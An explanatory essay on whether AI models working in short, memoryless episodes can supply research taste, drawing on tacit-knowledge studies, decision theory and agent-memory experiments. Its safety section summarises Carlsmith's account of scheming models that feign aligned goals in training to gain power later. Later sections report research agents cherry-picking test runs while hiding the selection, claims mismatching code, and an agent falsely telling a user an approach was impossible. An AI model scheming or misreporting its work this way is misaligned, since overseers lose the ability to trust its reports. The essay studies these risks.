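# Can fresh-context AI models supply research taste and project direction?

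## What research taste is, and why short episodes put it in question

Research taste is the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and what to conclude from results, before anyone knows how the work will turn out. It explains why one of two researchers with equal technical skill keeps choosing more fruitful work. Language models can now do much of the coding and experimenting that research needs, but it remains an open question who, or what, should decide what they work on. A human researcher brings years of experience to that decision, whereas a model usually works in bounded episodes and starts each one with no memory of the last, except for any text it is given. It is not obvious whether a series of such episodes can direct a project that lasts months, or whether that takes one agent that learns as it goes.

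### Definitions of taste

An early and famous account, Hamming's talk *You and Your Research* (1986), discusses important problems rather than taste. Drawing on thirty years at Bell Labs, Hamming asked why so few scientists make lasting contributions. He considered a problem important only if a researcher has a reasonable way to attack it. Physicists at Bell Labs ignored time travel, teleportation and antigravity, which would be worth any sum of money, because nobody knew how to approach them. He said great scientists keep between 10 and 20 important problems in mind while they look for an attack, which is slightly inconsistent with his definition. When a new idea bears on one of these problems, they drop everything else and pursue it. He also passed on a remark by his boss, Bode, that knowledge and productivity behave like compound interest, because the more a person knows, the faster that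 person learns.

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Chris Olah defines taste more narrowly, as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He says it grows slowly because testing an idea properly often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Many of his exercises are ways to get feedback faster, such as asking a mentor to score a list of ideas from 1 to 10. In an interview, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he also counts choosing how to attack a problem as part of taste, distinguishes taste from technique, and says taste is probably the hardest to develop.

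Olah warns that researchers get attached to a line of work because they have already put time into it. He suggests taking a week or two every year or two to list the alternatives and ask what one would choose if starting from scratch. But he also warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work, since taste needs theoretical knowledge and what he calls intimacy with the research. A fresh start removes the attachment but doesn't provide the intimacy. Hamming was similarly divided. He compared the growth of knowledge to compound interest, but he also wanted researchers to change fields about every seven years, because experienced researchers keep using techniques after they have become outdated.

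Other researchers use the word more broadly, for any decision in a project that has no obvious right answer, such as whether an odd result deserves a week of attention or whether an experiment will distinguish between two explanations. These skills develop at different speeds because feedback on the design of an experiment can arrive within hours or days, while feedback on the choice of a project may take months or years. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into three abilities: picking interesting problems, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. Its benchmark covers experiments but not the choice of problem. The division is useful because a model could be good at one of these abilities and poor at another, and a single verdict on its taste would hide the difference.

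### Four decisions in one project

Researchers use taste when they choose a question, choose the next experiment, abandon a line of work, or steer an agenda over months. An invented example, with a setting borrowed from a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published, shows how different these decisions are. A small team has raw web pages in nine languages and enough computing power to train a small language model many times. The pages contain more than a billion tokens of German (a token is a word or a piece of one) but only 38 million of Basque, and the model is bad at Basque.

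The team first has to choose a question. It could ask how to filter out junk pages, whether text in other languages helps with Basque, or how many times a model can train on the same scarce text before it stops learning from it. Nobody can say in advance which question will lead to a useful result. The team picks the one about repeated text because each training run takes a couple of hours, so the team has what Hamming called an attack, a workable way to approach the problem.

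Then the team repeatedly has to choose the next experiment. Suppose the model improves with four passes over the Basque text and does very slightly worse with eight. The team could try sixteen, or it could repeat the runs at four and eight with different random starting points to find out whether the small drop is noise. The choice depends on how the team interprets the result it already has, and so do the team's other decisions.

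By week five, one member has a side project, a filter that keeps only well-written Basque pages. Three versions have failed to beat random selection, each with a plausible excuse. Abandoning the filter means deciding that another version isn't worth a week, even if the last failure can be explained. The member who built it knows the most about it but is also the most attached to it.

In month four someone reads through a sample of the pages and finds that many of the "Basque" ones are mostly Spanish. Someone then has to decide whether the project should switch from rereading to language labels. Hamming kept Friday afternoons for questions this large, after finding that he believed one thing mattered but had spent the week on another. The bad labels may also be the only reason the filter failed in week five. If the notes from that week contain only the words "quality filter, no gain", a newcomer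 probably won't try the filter again, but someone who remembers what the filtered pages looked like might.

### What a model carries from one episode to the next

A language model in the team's place can draw only on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed during ordinary use. They hold the model's general knowledge and whatever judgment training gave it. The context is the text the model can read while it works, including instructions, results and its own earlier output. An episode is one bounded stretch of work, after which the system discards the context. To carry project-specific information into the next episode, the model or a person writes a project record (notes, logs, summaries), which the model reads when that episode begins. A fresh-context model makes its decisions this way, with no memory of earlier work beyond what someone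 gives it to read.

A bigger context postpones the problem. *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on running such systems, reports that even a window of about a million tokens can run out. The agent must then give up or compact, which means replacing the long context with a shorter summary so that the same run can continue. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that recall gets worse as the context fills, so an agent may get less from each token well before it reaches the limit. An agent that has compacted its context twenty times therefore depends on summaries too, and differs from a fresh-context model with a good record only in degree. The difference depends largely on how much the summaries keep and who chose what to keep.

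"Persistent agent" can mean an agent with a continuing context, compacted or not, or one whose weights keep being updated. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes an arrangement of the second kind, in which a developer keeps sampling a model's interactions with users after release, scores them, and uses the scores to update the weights. The two kinds of persistence preserve different things. In the Basque project, an agent with a continuing context could still have access to the filtered pages in month four, if no compaction had dropped them. An agent with updated weights might be better at judging filters in general but retain no trace of those pages.

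A fresh-context model brings the judgment in its weights to every episode, so it resembles an experienced consultant with an hour to read the file more than a first-year student. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste*, an essay on why models lag at long-term research taste, describes any agent at work on a task as bringing learned intuitions and improving them by exploring. The fresh-context model keeps the intuitions but risks losing the improvement unless the record or a later round of training preserves it.

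### Why anyone would want short episodes

Short episodes may improve recall, but the weightier reason to favor them is safety, for which the main source is Carlsmith's report on scheming. A scheming AI pretends during training to have the motives its developers want, in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human, aware of its own situation, and trained by standard methods on varied long-horizon tasks. He also suggested that training on shorter-horizon tasks might be a fairly simple way to reduce the risk. A schemer needs a beyond-episode goal, which is a goal about what happens after the period over which training rewards the model. A model that cares only about reward within that period has no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later.

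Carlsmith uses "episode" to mean the span of time over which training directly punishes a model for ignoring consequences. If training runs from January to July, an episode cannot exceed six months, because no update to the weights can reflect anything that happens later. An episode need not match a working session. Carlsmith cites experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which a simple learning algorithm, designed to ignore later rewards, sometimes learned to give up reward in one session for the benefit of the next. The same could happen with research models. If a developer scored the notes from Monday's session by how the project stood in June, the model would work in short sessions but still be trained on a distant outcome. Wiping the context therefore shortens the episode only if the reward also depends on short-term results.

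Carlsmith thinks both ways of training a model toward long-term goals make scheming more likely. The first is to train on long episodes, such as ones lasting a month. This puts no direct pressure on the model to care about what happens after the episode ends, and he admits that part of his worry is a hazy intuition he cannot justify. His more concrete worry is that the model practises reasoning about distant consequences and picks up habits of attention that would help a schemer. The second is to keep episodes short but reward behaviour that looks likely to serve a distant goal, such as next year's profits. This might only teach the model to please its assessors. If it works, however, episode length no longer limits how far ahead the model learns to look, and assessors who are guessing at consequences will struggle to tell which long-term goal they have instilled.

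Useful research may not require models to supply taste or direction. Carlsmith thinks models can do much of alignment research over fairly short timescales, through work such as brief experiments, supervised papers, bug hunts and security tests. Even a long project could proceed this way if supervisors can recognise a good next step that they could not have found themselves. He illustrates this with a plan to make a billion dollars, in which the model optimises only for the reward on its current step. He suggests thinking of such a system as "a succession of distinct agents", which is close to what a fresh-context researcher is.

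Carlsmith gives his own reasons for doubt. The long-term tasks that safety requires may be so hard that people cannot check the work. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-horizon model into a dangerous long-horizon one. And the approach may lose out to the simpler method of training long-horizon agents directly.

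The worries about checking and about competition both depend on taste. If it takes months to find out whether a research question was good, as Olah holds, then a supervisor who approves this week's question is relying mostly on personal taste. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) goes further, arguing that alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks on which human judgment errs systematically, so errors could pass undetected even if no model is scheming. In a later essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is most hopeful about research that experiments or formal methods can check, and proposes using a great deal of it to help automate the remaining, conceptual work. Choosing what to work on seems closer to conceptual work.

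If persistent agents choose better research questions, competing laboratories will have a strong reason to build them whatever the risk. Carlsmith thought people might well train long-horizon models anyway. Doing so is also easier now than in 2023. *Takes on Automating Alignment*, a forum post, observes that models have recently become good at long tasks, especially those that allow quick feedback. The safety case for short episodes is therefore much stronger if models limited to them lose little research taste.

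Opinion falls into three camps on whether fresh-context models can supply research taste. The first holds that judgment builds up in whoever does the work, much of it as tacit knowledge (know-how that a person can use but not fully put into words), so a long project needs a persistent agent. The second holds that a careful written record lets a fresh-context model decide as well as the agent that did the work, and perhaps better, since it has no past work to defend. The third would train judgment into the model's weights between episodes, so that each episode starts with better taste and the record only has to supply the project's facts.

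## The case that judgment must accumulate in one researcher

People who think a long project needs a persistent agent make three separate arguments. The first is that nobody can fully write down the know-how a project depends on. The second is that reliable intuition comes from practice with feedback, which someone who only reads notes hasn't had. The third is that original work continues a line of thought and suffers from interruption. Each could be an argument for experience in the field or for experience with the particular project. The difference matters because a model's fixed weights may hold plenty of experience of the field but none of a project that began after training.

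### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who held that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable" (quoted in the book chapter *Introduction: Tacit Knowledge*, 2014). Written instructions only help a reader who already knows how to use them. In an example from the sociologist Harry Collins, a pupil can memorise the rules for solving equations but must also understand that x means the same in chalk as in print, and nobody could finish a list of such rules. Collins made Polanyi's idea easier to study by following laboratories as they tried to copy each other's work.

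*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their members, and later visited the North American laboratories they had learned from. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked at one.

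Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the builders themselves did not know what mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor. People working from the circuit diagram naturally put it on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they built one too. Experts could also be wrong about what was difficult. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. But a third had filed the shapes roughly from templates and a fourth had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

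The second case, from *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), concerns the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, which measures how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. A Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million for about twenty years, while nobody elsewhere could get above about 50 million. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow, but they did not measure a high value in either place. They first measured one, above 100 million, when Chekhov returned for another week in June 1999.

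The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread, sets it vibrating in a vacuum and times the decay. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. By watching Chekhov, the Glasgow team learned to use a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal. They also learned to do exploratory runs at a poorer vacuum, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each run. They switched from steel piano wire to fine silk, kept readjusting the clamp by tiny amounts, and greased the thread with lard or by running it behind an ear. The Moscow group's book already mentioned pork fat and showed a crystal on a very short thread, though a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic.

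The leader of the Glasgow team thought the main thing they learned was patience. When several runs in a morning gave the same value, the team used to be tempted to accept it, whereas Chekhov would vary the set-up for days before believing it. Knowing when to trust a result is a matter of research taste more than handiwork. The visits also affected the direction of the project. Between visits, the team spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions on a crystal Chekhov had left behind, without success. They kept going because a week of working beside him had convinced them that he knew what he was doing. He later checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. Someone with only the log of those three weeks would have had a reasonable case for giving up.

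These are good examples of written accounts failing, but they don't quite show that such knowledge has to stay in one head. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on:

- things the experimenters hide or have no room to print;
- things they don't think to mention, because they and their readers attend to different variables;
- things one can show but not describe;
- things they do without realising that they matter;
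- abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that people have without knowing how.

Collins found none of the last kind passing between the Moscow and Glasgow groups, because both already shared the general habits of science. Much of the rest is now in print because he observed it and wrote it down. The clearest exception is the right amount of grease, which one experimenter judged by the look of the band it left on the crystal. Kiesling's *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* reports that Collins came to think Polanyi had made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is.

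Two copies of the same model share even more background than two physics laboratories do. The more likely problem between episodes is that the model writing the notes doesn't know which details will matter, and the model reading them can't watch the earlier work. Most of what Chekhov brought to Glasgow was experience with a technique that he could have applied to any crystal. In principle, a model's weights could contain that kind of experience.

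### Intuition needs feedback

Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) helps explain why a researcher's hunches might deserve trust. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong. To their surprise, they mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back what the expert has stored in memory.

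Skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning signs that really do go with particular outcomes, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses and fire commanders can have both. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters cannot, however experienced they are, because their environments lack valid cues to learn. The environment can still involve chance. Poker players, for example, develop real skill even though good bets often lose. In all these cases, confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

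Research partly meets the requirements. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with genuine expertise that includes physicists and mathematicians. But they also argue that professionals are usually skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. In their first study together, Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert methodologists and statisticians, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases an experiment should have. Researchers make this judgment all the time, and these experts knew the rules for working out the answer. Their intuitions were still wrong, despite years of experience.

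In the Basque project, a persistent agent could see several hundred experimental results over a few months and learn roughly how much they vary by chance. But it would get feedback on its choice of question only once, at the end, and that feedback is hard to interpret because a good question can fail through bad execution. The agent would therefore learn almost nothing about choosing agendas. If a researcher gets such feedback a few times a year, as Olah suggests, a thirty-year career provides perhaps a hundred instances. Chess masters, by an estimate that Kahneman and Klein quote, can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. These numbers measure different things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that experience is least reliable for the big choices, where people tend to defer to it most.

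The same article gives some evidence against the claim that intuition stays with the person who acquired it. Nurses in a neonatal unit could recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, but at first could not explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues they were using. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A later team used the cues to create a course for new nurses. In another study, a statistical formula fitted to each clinician's past diagnoses nearly always did better on new cases than the clinician, because it applied the same judgment more consistently. So someone else can sometimes recover an expert's judgment by asking good questions, or by analyzing the expert's past decisions alone.

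Taste also looks a bit like a capital stock. It grows as a researcher or team observes experiments, and it depreciates as people forget and the field moves on to problems where old hunches no longer apply. Suppose T is the current stock of taste, E the number of experiments observed in a year, s the taste gained from each, and d the fraction of the stock lost each year. Next year's taste is then (1 − d)T + sE, and in the long run taste settles at sE/d. If the field speeds up enough to double d, a researcher has to observe twice as many experiments, or learn twice as much from each, to keep the same level of taste.

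This model is crude, but it helps the case for accumulation. AI research moves fast, so d is high, and the taste in an AI's fixed weights starts losing value as soon as training ends. Extra thinking is probably a weak substitute, since generating more proposals and picking the best has diminishing returns. However, the model doesn't require the stock to belong to one agent. Experiments observed second-hand also count towards E, though presumably with a lower s, and a team can hold taste that no single member has. Thousands of copies of an AI could pool more observations than any person makes in a lifetime. The model is therefore a good argument for continued learning, but it provides little evidence on whether one agent must do all of it.

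### Original work as a continuing line of thought

The third argument has an ambitious version and a practical one. The AI-safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), makes the ambitious version in *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity*. A mind that understands far more than the minds around it can't have copied that understanding from them, so it must have created much of it. This creation is hard to separate from the mind's everyday work, which keeps requiring small inventions. A chess player who believes in developing pieces quickly still has to work out what that means in an odd position. Scribes who wanted to record particular words found small tricks that added up to new scripts. A strong mind therefore keeps learning for as long as it works. Benson-Tilsen grants that one can imagine a mind that does all this and remembers none of it, but calls that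 "a delicate, probably unnatural carving".

A fresh-context model is more or less an example of that separation. A commenter on the essay pointed out that neural networks already do a good deal of reasoning and then discard it, so the separation may not be so delicate. Benson-Tilsen answered that when people perform some language tasks, they do something crucial to being smart, which a language model skips even when it performs the task well. This claim is hard to disprove because it allows for good performance. Since then, developers have made models much better at long tasks while leaving their weights fixed during use, which seems to favour the commenter.

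Benson-Tilsen was also addressing a different question in the essay, namely whether people could stop a very powerful AI from improving without switching it off. The premise concerns minds much more capable than everything around them, and directing an ordinary research project sensibly may not require such a mind. In a later dialogue with Abram Demski, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argued that AI with general human-level abilities is not extremely likely within ten years. Someone could accept that and still think short episodes are enough for much useful research.

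The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the practical version of this case in a 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, based on more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to help with transcripts, clips and essays. Patel rated the models about five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve. A model would start making good suggestions about four paragraphs into an essay, after seeing how Patel rewrote the earlier ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Human editors got better because they kept noticing small things. Patel compares relying on written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving instructions to the next, who has also never played.

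Patel has kept to this view. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at dinner with the biologist said one could easily train a model to do that. Patel answers that jobs contain hundreds of such judgments, which depend on things like how one laboratory prepares its slides, and it isn't worth building a training process for each. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) repeats the saxophone argument and applies it to models that write files for themselves between sessions.

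The saxophone comparison understates how useful written notes are. Its students have never touched the instrument, whereas a fresh-context model is more like an experienced consultant reading a file. The macrophage example is better because the missing skill is specific to one laboratory.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI-safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that people and models differ only in degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could do much the same for a model. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that other weaknesses held models back more on most useful tasks. His reply is fair for jobs that thousands of people do, but less convincing for research, where a project may offer only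 a handful of examples to learn from.

Another reply, to the December essay, was that a large group of models could make up for slow learning by gathering data from thousands of copies and training on it. The group might need a thousand times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The reply's writer made an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. A long research project has the same problem, since it happens only once. Pooling data would give every copy more experience of the field, but not of a project that only one of them had worked on.

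It is unclear how long this will matter. In the June 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and in 2026 he still described continual learning as something to come. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks, and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, expected a satisfying solution in 2026. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also argues that methods for updating weights may be closer than people assume. *Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that long contexts and good notes can replace such methods for most purposes.

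If this kind of learning does come, it will make models harder to keep safe. Patel points out that nearly all current alignment methods try to make a fixed set of weights behave well, and knows of little research on how to keep a model from drifting into a deceptive character, or from absorbing a user's sabotage, while its weights change every day. A research agent that learned in this way might gain taste, but its developers could rely less and less on the checks they made before release.

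### Failures that papers leave out

One reply to all three arguments is that a model has already read far more research than any person could. If taste grows through experiments observed at second hand, training should have given the model a great deal of it in every field. But researchers mostly publish what worked, and they tidy it up first. Collins complains that scientific papers usually leave out how hard a result was to get, and proposes that experimenters add a few lines about it. In the sample wording, a team reports that it needed seventeen months and about 165 runs to get its first success, and that each new sample since has taken one to thirteen runs.

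This omission especially harms taste. To judge whether an idea is worth a month, a researcher wants to know how often equally promising ideas failed, and someone who has read only about the successes can't tell. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, such a reader has had plenty of practice with hardly any feedback. An experienced researcher has at least seen their own failures and their colleagues'. A model may have read a hundred times as much as that researcher and still be too optimistic about what will work, or give up too early on something that always takes seventeen months.

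But this is a gap in experience of the field, and a persistent agent isn't the only remedy. Laboratories have logs of their failures, and a developer could train a model on them. The case for a persistent agent is strongest when it rests on knowledge of what happened in a particular project, which no training run can provide in advance. Patel describes a coding model that often undid an improvement the two of them had worked hard to find, because the session summary had left out the reason for it. An agent that still had the whole session in its context could have looked up the reason, but so could a fresh agent if the summary had included a sentence explaining it.

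## The case that a good written record is enough

Patel's coding model undid an improvement because its summary lacked one sentence, which suggests that a good enough written record could replace memory of the work. If the record holds everything from the project that bears on the next decision, a fresh-context model can read it and choose as well as the agent that did the work, because that agent's other memories wouldn't help it decide. Theorists worked out an exact version of this argument in the 1960s, but it needs assumptions that often don't hold in research. The case for records therefore depends on how far research departs from those assumptions and how much a careful writer can make up for it.

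### What a decision needs from the past

In a sequential decision problem, an agent acts many times, observes something after each action, and tries to do well over the whole run. Its best next action could depend on everything that has happened so far, but usually much of the history makes no difference. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant to the choice. If h is the full history and S(h) is the summary, then S is sufficient when, for every plan the agent could follow from here,

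P(future | h, plan) = P(future | S(h), plan),

where "future" covers all later observations and rewards. Two histories with the same summary then call for the same next action, and someone who knows S(h) gains nothing by learning h. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) also requires that the new summary follow from the old one, the latest action and the latest observation. A chain of short episodes needs this too, because each session has to write the next record from the previous record and its own results.

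The standard example is the belief state, which gives a probability to each state the world might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with an agent in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent is equally likely to start in any of those three. A move east works 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent west. After one move east without seeing the goal, the probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another, they are 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the agent is probably at the east end and should turn back. A second agent that received only these four numbers could choose its next moves just as well as the agent that made the first two.

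The belief state has to include the uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the most probable state isn't enough, because a robot should look for a landmark if its location is uncertain and keep moving if it isn't. Research notes need to include uncertainty too. If the Basque team writes "the drop at eight passes is noise" without saying how sure it is, the next reader has no reason to spend two hours on a repeat run.

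### Ranking competing projects

A research group with several lines of work faces a special case of this problem, in which it works on one line at each step and leaves the others alone. John Gittins, whose doctoral thesis was about allocating resources in chemical research, found the best policy in the 1970s, usually cited to his 1979 paper. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem* lists research projects among the applications.

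The Gittins index gives each project a number. Suppose a reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor β for each step of delay. For a project in state x, the index is

G(x) = the largest possible value of (expected discounted reward before stopping) ÷ (expected discounted time before stopping),

where the group may choose any rule for when to stop. This is the best average rate of return the project offers from here, given the freedom to quit. It is also the most that a gambler would pay per step to keep the project going with that freedom. The theorem is that a group maximises its expected discounted reward by always working on the project with the highest index.

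Each index depends only on that project's own current state, so a newcomer needs to know where each project stands, not how it got there. If every trial of a project succeeds or fails with a fixed but unknown probability, the state is just its numbers of successes and failures. The newcomer needs both numbers because success rates alone can rank projects wrongly. In Weber's table for β = 0.9, a project with one success in three trials has an index of 0.5163, and one with five successes in eleven has 0.5156. The group should very slightly prefer the first, despite its worse rate, because there is more left to learn about it.

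The theorem assumes that a project stays the same while nobody works on it and that work on one project reveals nothing about another. Research breaks both assumptions, because a rival may publish while a project is idle, and one discovery may affect several projects, as the mislabelled Basque pages did. A record could still be sufficient, but it would have to cover the links between projects, and ranking projects separately might no longer give the best choice.

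### Ten trials and a change of method

Suppose a line of research has had 3 successes in 10 trials, and the team has time for one more trial, which it can use on the same line or on one that nobody has tried. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the estimated rate after s successes and f failures is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). That gives 4/12, or 0.33, for the old line and 1/2 for the untried one. Both the person who ran the trials and a fresh reader with the two counts would choose the untried line. If the success rate never changed, the counts are a sufficient statistic, so knowing the order of the results would not improve the estimate.

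Now suppose the first six trials failed, the team changed its method, and three of the last four succeeded. The estimate for the new method is 4/6, or 0.67, so the team should stay with the old line. A reader who sees only "3 of 10", an accurate summary that omits the change of method, will still leave that line, accepting a 0.5 chance of success instead of 0.67.

The late successes might have been luck, but a reader with the full sequence can check by comparing two hypotheses. The first is that a single success rate held throughout, and the second is that the two methods had separate rates, each with a uniform prior. The probability of this exact sequence is 1/1320 under the first and 1/140 under the second, so the results favour a real change by about nine to one. Even a reader who had given the change only a 10% chance of mattering should now think it slightly more likely than not that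 it did, which is just enough to favour returning to the old line.

The reversal also holds when the team has many trials left. With β at 0.9, Weber's table gives an index of 0.39 for 3 successes in 10, 0.70 for an untried line and 0.75 for 3 in 4. The margin between the last two is smaller than with one trial left because there is more to learn from the untried line.

Adding one line to the record, "0 of 6 with the old method, 3 of 4 with the new", would have fixed this. The person who ran the trials would then have no advantage over someone reading the record, but it is hard to know that the line needs to be written.

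### Details that nobody expected to need

A record suffices only if its writer foresaw which details would matter. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a system for storing long agent histories, gives the formal reason. If summarizing loses information, at least two different histories must produce the same summary. Nobody can then use that summary to answer a question that depends on the difference between them. A longer summary makes this problem less likely but can't rule it out. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a working agent that had narrowed its search to three candidates. Its summary omitted the correct one, and the agent never recovered it.

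Hypotheses that nobody has framed yet are a harder problem, and they are a reason to keep raw evidence, which later readers can reinterpret. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of the world, so a belief state can assign a probability to every possibility. Researchers don't have a complete list of possibilities, and an important result often adds one. In week five of the Basque project, nobody had considered that the pages might be in the wrong language. After the filter failed, a perfect belief state over the team's hypotheses would have shown a lower probability that filtering helps. That number would have been useless for testing the wrong-language idea in month four, but twenty of the filtered pages could have settled it in minutes.

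Experiments that replace a model's history with its own summary give mixed results. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) had models play games such as Wordle and Mastermind while keeping only a written summary of what they believed, which they updated after each move. Compared with the same models given their full history, success fell by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models left things out, remembered events that had not happened, or reasoned badly (one assumed that a secret code could not repeat a digit), and then carried the error forward. The writer of a Wordle summary knows exactly what it is for, so these failures weren't due to a lack of foresight and should respond to training. When Lidayan and colleagues rewarded a model in a collaborative coding task for summaries from which the past could be reconstructed, the gap with full history shrank from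 21% to 8%.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides the best evidence that a written record is enough. Its agent searches the web and maintains a written belief, which consists of a probability, the evidence for and against, and a list of open questions. On 100 forecasting questions, Murphy compared a version that kept its whole history with one that kept only its latest belief and search result. The belief-only version scored 75.1 and the full-history version 72.7, on a scale where 50 is chance. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so the gain may not be real, but discarding the history did no visible harm. However, a forecaster knows the question from the start, and these runs lasted at most ten steps, so the result is weaker evidence about projects where the question may change.

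Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied something closer to project direction. A coding agent using a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, had to stop stray line breaks from appearing when a user copied text from a terminal program. The agent found a way to intercept the program's copy function and decided, in its private reasoning, to use that method. Its context filled up before it wrote any code. After compaction, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction, changing only what the agent could read afterwards.

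| What the agent could read | Runs that kept the plan |
|---|---|
| Full history | 15 of 15 |
| All its visible prose, word for word, with a searchable log | 24 of 35 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| An automatic digest with a searchable log | 12 of 35 |

Of the 35 model-written summaries, 26 stated flatly that the approach couldn't work, although the agent had concluded that it could. This mistake was easier to make because the summariser hadn't seen the agent's private reasoning. Some agents then mistook the summary's conclusion for their own, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no way in. With a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Terra, none of 20 runs kept the plan after a summary, but 14 of 20 did with the verbatim prose, even though the log search could not return the reasoning that contained the decision. The agent's remarks about what it was checking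 evidently preserved much of its intention.

This is only one case, and keeping to a plan isn't always good judgment. Here, though, the plan was closer to what the user had asked for, and most of the agents that dropped it did so because of a false belief. The uncompacted agents sometimes had the same doubts, but they could see how they had resolved those doubts. A project record should therefore include the decision, the objections the team considered, and why it rejected them.

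### Records written by an interested party

A writer may also leave things out because they are unwelcome. The member who built the Basque filter might describe the three excuses in more detail than the three failures. If the record of the ten trials included only the successes, a fresh reader would estimate the success rate at 4/5 and confidently continue that line of work.

AI research systems already produce records with this kind of bias. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two systems that automate research from idea to paper, using an invented task that could not have appeared in the systems' training data. Both systems chose which experiments to report using a score based partly on test results, and they favoured runs that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes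 agents that ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this selection only in passing or not at all, though their transcripts show that they were aware of it.

Rerunning the code doesn't necessarily expose such problems. *Beyond the Text* (2026) compared the claims with the code in 96 repositories of agent-made research and found at least one mismatch in 28. Another check reproduced the reported numbers for 33 repositories, but in eight of those the code didn't match the claims. A model that inherited one of those eight projects in a later episode could confirm the reported numbers and still be wrong about what produced them.

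### Keeping the full log

One remedy is to keep everything and let later readers search it, so nobody has to predict what they will need. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the raw trace next to the summary. If the summary omits a detail that later matters, someone can change the rule for writing summaries and rebuild the summary from the trace. Some research systems go further and build the whole project on a shared record. In *XScientist* (2026), for example, failed attempts stay visible and nobody can overwrite them.

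Full logs are a better substitute for memory in an AI project than in a human one. A physicist's notebook leaves out tacit knowledge, such as how the grease on a thread should look. A model's experience of a project consists almost entirely of text it has read or written, and a log can contain all of it if the developer also saves the model's private reasoning. An agent with a continuing context then has no information that a fresh reader couldn't look up, though it still has the advantage of seeing that information without asking for it.

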